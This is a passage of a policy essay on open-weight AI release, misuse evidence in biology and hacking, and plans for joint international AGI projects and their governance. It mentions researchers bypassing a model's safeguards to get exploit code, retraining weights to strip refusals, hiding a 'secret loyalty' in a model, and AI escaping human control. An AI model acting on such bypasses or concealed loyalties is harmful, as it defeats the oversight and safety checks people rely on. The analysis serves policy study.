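Nobody knows how well filtering works at the frontier, since the models in the study had only 6.9 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Apertus. These models could still answer a dangerous question if the user supplied a document containing the answer, and every defence in the study failed when this was combined with further training. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering can remove whole fields of science but does little about narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt to apply filtering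 to gpt-oss achieved little. Hacking is an especially difficult case, because defending networks takes largely the same knowledge as attacking them.

### What people have done with open models

The clearest documented harm from open-weight models is the production of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them. The evidence on misuse in biology and hacking is more mixed.

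*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves skills that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

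| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. AI users did get further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

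The trial is only moderately reassuring. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the trial is a fair guide to what an equally capable open model would offer. But those models date from the summer of 2025, and open models, now only months behind the frontier, have long since passed that level. On the other hand, a novice working alone would find the work much harder than the participants did, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project.

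People are already using AI models for hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen many more attacks by people using AI agents since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI companies' online services, so restricted models also contribute. The statement does not give the share of attacks that involve each type of model.

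Attackers like open models partly because they cost less to use. AISI tested models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. One attempt cost roughly $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The British agency also says that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This partly supports LAION, since defenders who follow good practice can cope with widely available AI. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and many hospitals and town councils don't follow good practice.

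### What would one more open model add?

To assess the risk of misuse before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained harmful versions of the larger model, as an attacker might. It concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even these stayed below its "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry and hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model from another developer already did about as well as gpt-oss.

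An article on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also argues that there is less to gain from restricting a closed model when a free one can do much of the same work. Its example is the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, which came out within about two months of its closed American rivals and was competitive on structured hacking tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

The comparison with existing models is sensible for any one release, but small steps add up. If five developers in turn each release a model 10% more capable than the last, each adds little, but together they raise capability by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A public project also faces a tradeoff, since releasing a model better than the best free one would add danger as well as benefit, while releasing a worse one would add almost no danger but not much benefit.

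### Between open and closed

Brundage sets out several ways for a joint project to share its AI, with fewer restrictions as the danger falls. These options are also useful for a public rival. The table adds two more, research access and delayed release.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Can the project detect misuse? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the full model | The project | Often | Yes |
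| Weaker version online | The project | Often | Yes |
| Secure national data centre | A member country | Only with the member's help | Depends on the design |
| Research access | Usually the project | Often | Yes |
| Delayed open release | Anyone | No | Not after release |

A project that can cut off a criminal's access to its models can also cut off a government ministry's, so almost every safety gain here makes users somewhat less independent.

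The project could offer remote access to the full model, as commercial services do today, perhaps with a limit on each user's requests. This could spread the use of AI more widely than open weights would, because users need an internet connection but no chips. Ho and colleagues warn, however, that some societies lack good connections or people trained to use AI. The project would keep control of the model and could check who its customers are and ban those who misuse it, but the trade in illegal access shows that determined attackers sometimes get round such controls.

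The project could give more people access to a weaker version of its model, either by training a smaller model to imitate the full one or by limiting how much computing the full model does for each answer. The limit works only when people use the model online, since anyone who has the weights can use as much computing power as they like. Weaker versions give more people a useful tool but leave the best one with the project. They are also a crude protection against misuse, because they are worse at everything, including useful subjects such as medicine. Filtering out one dangerous subject takes much less away from honest users.

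Member countries could each run the model at home in secure national data centres, which Brundage calls "secure-datacenters-in-a-box". Of the options short of open release, this would leave members least dependent on the project. However, misuse would be harder to detect because the project would have to rely on each member to supervise use, and every new site would give thieves another target.

Technology that would let a project share a model without giving up control is still immature. Casper and colleagues doubt that tying a model to particular secure chips is practical outside a few niches. A project could also keep part of the model on its own servers, but that would slow the model down, attackers might be able to rebuild the missing part, and the member would again depend on the project. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, about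 a thousandth as many as Apertus has.

**Research access** would let approved scientists study the full model but not build products with it, so it would do almost nothing to reduce market concentration. But it would keep the developer from being the only one who knows how dangerous the model is, and the risk of misuse is small if the project knows who the scientists are. The project should also promise not to sue them for honest safety testing. Casper and colleagues note that some large open-weight developers impose legal or technical obstacles to such testing, even though anyone can download their models.

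With **delayed release**, the project would publish the weights after some months, which would eventually spread control as widely as immediate release. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. A deliberate delay would give them the same chance, but it would help less in biology, where defenders may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

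Delay can also remove most of the benefit of releasing a model. Suppose a public project matches the best closed models but withholds its weights for six months. Free models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an equally good free model would appear about two months before the project's release. The release would then matter mainly to customers who can't use a Chinese model.

Restrictions of any kind work only for a limited time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four, and many more groups could then build one.

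### A model that is dangerous only in biology

Suppose a project has just finished training a model. Its testers find that it could seriously help someone make a dangerous virus, but that in every other field it is no more dangerous than the free models already available.

An open project along LAION's lines would presumably move the full model to one of its secure laboratories and try to make a safe version for everyone else. Users could undo training that taught the model to refuse, so the project would have to train it again without the dangerous biology. For a run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models, that could take another four months on a machine like JUPITER. Filtering the data before the first run would take far less computing, but the project would have to decide what was dangerous before it had a model to test.

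The staff would then try to make the filtered version dangerous themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publish it if they failed. Schools, programmers and tax offices would lose almost nothing. Virologists would lose a useful tool unless they could work in the secure laboratory. A determined expert could still give the public version some of the missing papers, but would need to know which ones to look for.

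A restricted project could respond within days by offering the full model online with a filter for dangerous biology, letting approved laboratories use it without the filter, and allowing members to run it in secure data centres. Vaccine researchers would get the better tool, and nobody would have to repeat the training. But even a business that only wanted help with its accounts would depend on the project. A stolen laboratory password could also give a criminal unfiltered access, at least until someone noticed.

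The open and restricted projects are more alike than their supporters' arguments suggest, because both would keep the full model secure. The open project would let everyone else download a limited version, while the restricted project would give them accounts to use a model it hosts. If the open project misjudges the danger, it can't undo the release, because people will already have copies. The restricted project could widen access later if it had been too cautious, but outsiders may be unable to show that it should.

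For biology, the open project's approach looks better, provided that the project filters its training data and that filtering works on large models. For hacking, filtering would also remove material that defenders need, so remote access followed by a delayed release is probably better.

### Who decides?

OpenAI itself decided to release gpt-oss, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own tests of the model. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to oversee such decisions, because developers might not adopt proper standards voluntarily. LAION would reserve secure testing for the systems that are riskiest according to "broad scientific consensus".

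Experts would struggle to agree in time on how much a model helps with misuse. One could read Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence that AI helps novices only a little, while another could object that the trial might easily have missed a doubling of their odds of success. The results also came out six months after the last laboratory session, when newer models were already in use. If the project needed agreement before restricting anything, it would often act too late, but needing agreement before each release might mean it never released much.

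Brundage suggests giving governments and the public a say in the rules, and leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no more stake in the outcome than anyone else. That would make whoever controls access to the models more accountable, but they could still withdraw it. The project's members could vote to cut off a ministry that relied on its online model, much as foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

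Ho and colleagues compare their proposed body for distributing AI to several institutions, including the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, whose rules could be adapted to limit this power. The bank keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, and sells to those that meet criteria set in advance. An AI project could likewise publish its conditions for access, give reasons when it refuses someone, and let an independent panel hear appeals. It could also make every restriction expire after a year unless the panel renewed it, because a restriction protects nobody once many others can train an equally capable model. Members could go further and insist on copies in their own data centres that no vote could switch off, though countries outside the project would still have to ask for access.

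## Would a single joint project replace an oligopoly with a monopoly?

Merging every frontier effort into one would create a monopoly by definition. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the five leading American developers is about 2,200, based on each one's share of the compute the five used at the end of 2025. A merged project would score 10,000, the maximum. Supporters reply that several governments would control this monopoly, which would make it safer than a company's. That is true only if the other governments could stop the strongest one from taking over the project. Under the most detailed plan so far, the other governments could formally block some decisions but would struggle to stop the United States from keeping the technology for itself.

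### What a merger takes away

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the case against merging. At present, engineers at rival companies know enough to notice when a competitor's model behaves suspiciously, and they have a commercial reason to say so. A merger would put most of those engineers under one employer. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make it easier to hide a "secret loyalty" in a model, meaning the model serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

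Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, because customers will otherwise go to a rival. A lone project could keep its best model for itself and offer everyone else a weaker one. Like the firm with no close rival in the earlier price example, it could also charge more, and the governments that owned it would collect the profit.

A single project would also be closer to the US government. There is only one president and a limited number of senior officials, so they could work more closely with one project than with several. The project would gain government resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

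Rules could restore some of what competition provides. They could require the project to let many companies adapt its model and compete to sell it, to publish its risk analyses, and to stay out of political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson like these ideas but think they are less robust than having several projects, since a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. And if the project charged all the sellers a high price for the model, competition between them would not lower prices for customers very far.

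They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They say they may be wrong if the government can secure one project against theft but not several, or if regulation fails to restrain a race between companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who puts it at 50% has a much better reason to accept a monopoly, because race pressure would then be the larger danger. In the race model, going from two teams to one reduces the risk most, but it also removes the last competitor that could expose or resist an abuse of power.

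Hadshar and Davidson reject the claim that economics will force AI developers to merge anyway, which some people give as a reason to support a merger. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but the market can support two if revenue is more than double the cost of training. For example, if revenue is $15 billion and training costs $6 billion, two equal developers would each earn $7.5 billion and cover their costs. Governments can also be heavily involved without merging developers, as they are with defence contractors.

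### Who could step in?

A government can stop a company, as Anthropic's suspension of its two best models in June 2026 showed. The government has police, courts and an army, and can take over the company if necessary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government's own AI project faces no such check at home. Other countries would have to check the project, by threatening war or withholding parts for chips.

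This matters most if AI that can do AI research turns a small lead into a decisive one, because the first project to build it could then decide what happened to everyone else. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says the people most likely to attempt a takeover are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Coup plotters have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but they would not need that cooperation if they had an AI workforce that obeyed only them. A merged government project would bring the likely plotters together in the only project with an AI workforce capable of this.

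*AGI and World Government* nevertheless prefers a government project to a private one if a rapid takeoff is likely. A chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, and the government would probably seize the company eventually, in haste and without allies. The paper also prefers several governments to one because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. This is a good argument for an international merger over a national one, but a much weaker argument for either over several companies under a government that can restrain them.

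The comparison also depends on where a person lives. All five leading developers already answer to the US government, so a merger that gave Germany or South Korea a real vote could make those countries less dependent. An American who feared a takeover by the US government would lose a protection, because separate companies are harder to capture quietly than one project inside the state.

### One project, many decision-makers

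Brundage concedes that a badly designed merger could concentrate power further and make things much worse. He proposes "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". Countries already do this with CERN's shared machines and with electricity networks, where one company owns the wires but the law requires it to serve everyone.

Brundage would require wider agreement for decisions with higher stakes, much as American states must ratify changes to the US constitution. Everyone would know which staff could change a model's behaviour. Whistleblowers would have strong protection, and the project would remove leaders who deceived the public. He also sees a danger in spreading votes too widely, because a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the shared one while its own caught up.

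Electricity companies obey these rules because a government enforces them, but nobody would have that authority over an international project's most powerful member. CERN's members would gain little by seizing a collider. Brundage's internal checks would work best against a manager who tried to misuse the project in secret. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds similar checks, including an internal audit team, a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a response plan for power grabs from within. All these checks would do less against a government that openly decided to take over the project.

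The MAGIC plan would make the monopoly much stricter. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one highly secure facility and a worldwide ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. Cloud companies would have to refuse training runs above a set size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. That limit is very low today, since even Apertus took about six times as much computing. MAGIC would lower the limit as methods improved, so the ban would cover smaller and smaller projects.

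*Taking control* (2023), a follow-up proposal, says MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of the most dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote. They want many countries to join the ban and share the benefits, and far fewer to take part in the most advanced research. Scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for revealing classified information, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. These rules would protect the technology from theft, but they would also make it harder for members to learn that something had gone wrong. If someone captured the facility, the ban would leave no legal competitor to turn to.

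Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. This would help prevent the host country from dominating the project, although Singapore would struggle to defend the facility against either power. They also accept that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down. As an alternative, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and cite Yoshua Bengio for the idea.

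### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argues for laboratories in several democracies, independent of companies and governments but funded mostly with public money. They would develop AI that can defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would share their discoveries with each other but keep many of them from the public. An international body would set common rules and might pool some of the laboratories' money and computers.

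With several laboratories, each could check the others. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the rest would have systems at least as capable. Researchers would also try more approaches. Bengio expects some mild competition between the laboratories, which he considers healthy. Sharing discoveries should keep it mild, since it would stop any laboratory from getting far ahead. Gan's model of the race gave a similar result for companies that all published their findings at once.

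For this to work, the laboratories would need roughly equal computing power. If one of five equal laboratories were captured, the other four would together have four times as much as it did. But a government that had captured a laboratory could add the private data centres on its territory. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a takeover by the US government would still be hard to resist. Thieves would also have five places to look for the same secrets.

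It doesn't require companies to stop, so it is less of a monopoly than MAGIC but also less of a solution to the race. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, still names the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside misuse by weak actors and loss of control. If the partnership of bridge powers he proposed with Abecassis and colleagues could keep up, it would be an outside check on American AI without needing American permission.

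### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's plan gives much more detail about who would control a merged project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the American-led satellite organisation. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a short time, without leaving any single country in control of what follows. He also wants the plan to be acceptable to the United States. In the compromise described in Forethought's overview of the series, the United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would influence only a few important decisions.

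The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because chip production depends on them. Taiwan matters at least as much for chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares.

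The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Half its data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to off-switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

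Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they carried out no very large training runs without permission and did not attack members. They could buy cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and trade in AI products. They would also be promised that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and together they would receive 10% of the shares. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and every country outside it qualified, each would receive about $270 million from the equal half. India would receive roughly $10 billion more from the population half. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of these benefits, including trade in AI.

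The draft treaty leaves a large gap in the monopoly. The summary bans all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty requires permission only for training that uses more than 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that, so companies could have kept building models at or near the frontier without permission. The project could change the limit, and the United States could apparently do so alone, since changing it is not on the list of major decisions.

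MacAskill has become less sure that any such project is a good idea, and he doesn't plan to continue this line of research. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people want. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. He also worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions, and about whether well-regulated companies would concentrate power less.

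### Counting the votes

Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions need two thirds. They include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and which countries are in good standing. If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need almost 15 more points:

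66.7 − 52 = 14.7.

The United States and the other founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. Without outside support, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders to vote with it. It could instead ignore them and get the votes it needs from countries that had bought shares later.

Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the plan does not specify whether two thirds means two thirds of all shares or only of voting shares. If only voting shares count, company purchases would increase the American share of the vote. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

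| Shares without votes | Points that carry votes | American share of votes | Further points the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The 23% for sale, if companies buy it all | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

In the last two cases, the United States has a two-thirds majority by itself. It might also start with a two-thirds majority, since the project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, only 77 of the 100 points would exist. Other governments would have to buy just over one point to bring the United States below two thirds if countries in good standing could vote, or more than 11 if they could not.

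In MacAskill's summary, two thirds of the founders must also approve any major decision. The United States would then need the support of five others, perhaps its four Five Eyes partners and one more. But the draft treaty leaves this condition out, so an American government with two thirds of the votes could release a model's weights, declare a country to be in bad standing, or change the treaty itself without anyone else's consent.

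The omission is probably a slip in what MacAskill presents as a rough sketch, and the condition would be easy to add. The original Intelsat required a fixed number of votes on top of the American ones. That rule would be even simpler, and selling non-voting shares could not weaken it.

Even with the correction, the other founders could stop a model from being deployed but could not force its deployment, because the United States can block every decision with its 52%. Their power also depends on what counts as deployment, which the plan doesn't define. The United States might argue that using a new model inside the project, to do AI research or advise officials, needs no vote. The safety policy, which members would have to approve by a two-thirds majority, should cover internal use.

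All these terms would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The allies in the original Intelsat accepted poor terms at first because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that with AGI the lead might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. A lot could also change in those five years. In the more dramatic of MacAskill's scenarios, the economy doubles every year, so it would be 32 times as large after five years.

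### What would bind a member that holds half the computers?

If the project succeeds and the American government announces that it will keep the AI for itself, the other members could not vote to enforce the agreement against it. Enforcement is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the vote, and the other members can never have more than 48%.

They could try the off-switches, but the American half of the data centres would be on American soil, and a government planning a takeover would disconnect the switches first. Chips that stopped working unless the founders kept renewing permission would be harder to capture. But these chips would have to resist tampering by a state with physical access and plenty of time, and Brundage wrote in late 2024 that neither governments nor industry were prioritising chip-security features of this kind.

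Shared switches have a cost, too. If each of nine governments had a 1% chance a year of shutting the project down by mistake or because of a hacker, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

Requiring two or three governments to act together would reduce that risk, but it would also make an emergency shutdown slower.

MacAskill suspects that the United States "wouldn't stand for" foreign off-switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share. This would prevent the United States from seizing the foreign half, but the American half would keep running.

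Dividing the weights is more promising. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it and any smaller number learn nothing. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

y = 7 + 3x,

and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line and reveal the 7. One point by itself could lie on a line that crosses the axis anywhere. For nine founders, the project could use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice, it would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key.

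This protects a stored copy. But to run the model, a data centre has to unlock the weights and load them onto its chips, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Some chips have a protected area that would prevent this, but Brundage says a full-sized model doesn't fit in it. A government would therefore find it much easier to steal the model while it was running than to steal it from storage.

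The treaty also says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. A model that refused to help with a takeover could be a powerful protection, but anyone with the unlocked weights could train it to stop refusing. The rule would help most against a secret plot, where foreign staff or auditors might notice the retraining and raise the alarm in time.

The other founders' best protection would be their ability to carry on without the United States. Any six of the remaining eight could unlock the last stored version of the model, and they would have half the project's computers to run it on. The United States would gain much less from a takeover if its former partners had the same AI the next day. These partners could also stop supplying the machines and materials for making chips, although the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

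That protection also has weak points. The United States could add its private data centres to its half, and most of the engineers who know how to improve the model would probably work for American companies, so the other founders might fall behind within months. To make the threat credible, they would need their own teams, regular practice at training models, and perhaps a running copy of the newest one. A government deciding whether to join should probably bargain harder for these than for a few more votes. But each would also make it easier for a founder to start a rival project, which the merger was supposed to prevent.

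## Would governments and companies take part?

Enough governments would probably join a safety laboratory, and perhaps enough would join a partnership of bridge powers. A single joint project needs the United States and the leading companies, which currently have little reason to join.

### What the United States would get

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would share a technology in which it leads. In return, according to Forethought, it would get money, talent and secure supply chains.

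Cost savings are unlikely to persuade anyone to take part. The most expensive computer cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would cost $20.6 billion. If the other members paid 40% of that, the United States would save about $8 billion, roughly 1% of what the largest cloud companies are on course to invest this year. It would save over $80 billion on a cluster ten times as expensive, but that would matter only to a government that already wanted such a cluster.

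A better argument is that an international project could attract more talent. Foreign researchers may not want to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it. MacAskill thinks some of the best American researchers would also accept strict security more readily in an international project, especially if they disliked the president.

Supply chains matter most. The partners could promise to put American buyers first in line for chips, press the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Taiwan's TSMC to expand, and refuse to supply rivals. But the United States is already seeking this kind of cooperation through Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 that doesn't require it to share control of a model. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that "American-led systems" should be "the global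 default". A government with that aim would rather sell AI systems to other countries than own them jointly.

Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets. MacAskill admits that such threats are far from likely today. They would become more plausible if leaders believed that AI was about to speed up its own development, because countries without it might then fear losing all their power. He thinks a joint project is more likely in that situation, but that American leaders will more likely keep treating AI as something like electricity or the internet.

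### The June 2026 suspension

Other countries' interest in a joint project increased after the suspension of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the company received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but kept its older models running.

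Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to find weaknesses in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the same code. This is the company's own account, and it had a lot at stake. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests.

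On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned on 1 July.

The direct harm was probably small, since customers had used the models for only three days before losing them for less than three weeks. The political reaction was much larger. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for "AI sovereignty".

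They had good reasons to see the suspension as evidence of dependence. The order made no exception for allies and gave them no warning. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so a company that verified nationality would have cut off only foreigners. When Mythos came back, American organisations got it first. Data centres on home soil would not have helped. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that Washington can switch off an American service even if it runs on computers in France.

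Some people thought the order was meant to harm other countries. The French council interpreted it as an extension of American chip controls, meant partly to stop Chinese developers from training their own models on Fable's answers. Christakis (2026) disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate or excessive response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Anthropic's timeline fits Christakis's view better, but a hospital that loses access to its model is harmed just as much whatever the US government's motive.

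Several proposals that followed resemble a shared public project. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French council called for using part of the capacity of public supercomputers like JUPITER for frontier research. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries instead of trying to match the Americans.

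Governments were more cautious. According to Brookings, the EU joined Pax Silica in late June despite initial French opposition. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together against greater ones. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit the week after the order, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

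### What bridge powers risk

A joint project offers bridge powers protection from being cut off. Ben Harack, who worked on the memo by Abecassis and colleagues, adds in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that members would gain influence over how the world governs frontier AI.

The main risk for countries that take part is American retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose trade measures on semiconductors, or use military ties to discourage countries from joining. To become less dependent on American technology, the countries most worried about losing access to it would therefore have to risk that loss.

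They have some leverage, because American companies need European lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. Forethought lists withholding such supplies among the threats that might bring the United States into a joint project. Brookings advises against threatening this, because it would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. Brookings's advice is better for a partnership that needs American chips every year, and such threats make sense only for countries that think they are about to lose everything anyway.

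The US government has also become less tolerant of partners joining other groups. In January Helberg said he did not want a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. In the draft, quoted in Martina's Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the department warned that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

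The draft was obviously aimed at China's rival organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined in addition to Pax Silica. But the draft never names China, and Brookings notes that the wording could cover projects unconnected to China. A laboratory where Japan, South Korea and the EU trained their own model might well count as duplicative.

### Two blocs and no joint laboratory

Pax Silica is a non-binding agreement on the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. It gives its members access to shared investment opportunities, and it had 24 signatories by September.

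On 15 November the United States and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed a declaration in San Francisco. It proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, though Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved. Even the full sum would be less than 1% of what Juijn and colleagues wanted for a European laboratory.

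China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) started in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

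WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI, according to the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has announced a plan to train a frontier model jointly, and no other group of governments has founded a laboratory to do so.

China has good reasons to prefer its own organisation, WAICO. MacAskill's treaty would let China buy shares and, once it was a member, buy the best chips. In return, China would need permission for its largest training runs from a body in which the United States had 52% of the votes. China founded and hosts WAICO, and it can win influence there with models that its companies already give away.

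Poorer countries mainly want access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's concrete offer is modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. But WAICO also gives its members a formal role, which most plans for a bridge-power laboratory don't offer poorer countries.

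China's openness may not last. Martina reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. Such limits would give poorer countries a stronger interest in a public project that shared its results. They could contribute little money, but some could supply minerals, electricity or sites for data centres.

Their citizens may not agree to such a bargain. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against Pax Silica over a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

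### Why pay if the results are free?

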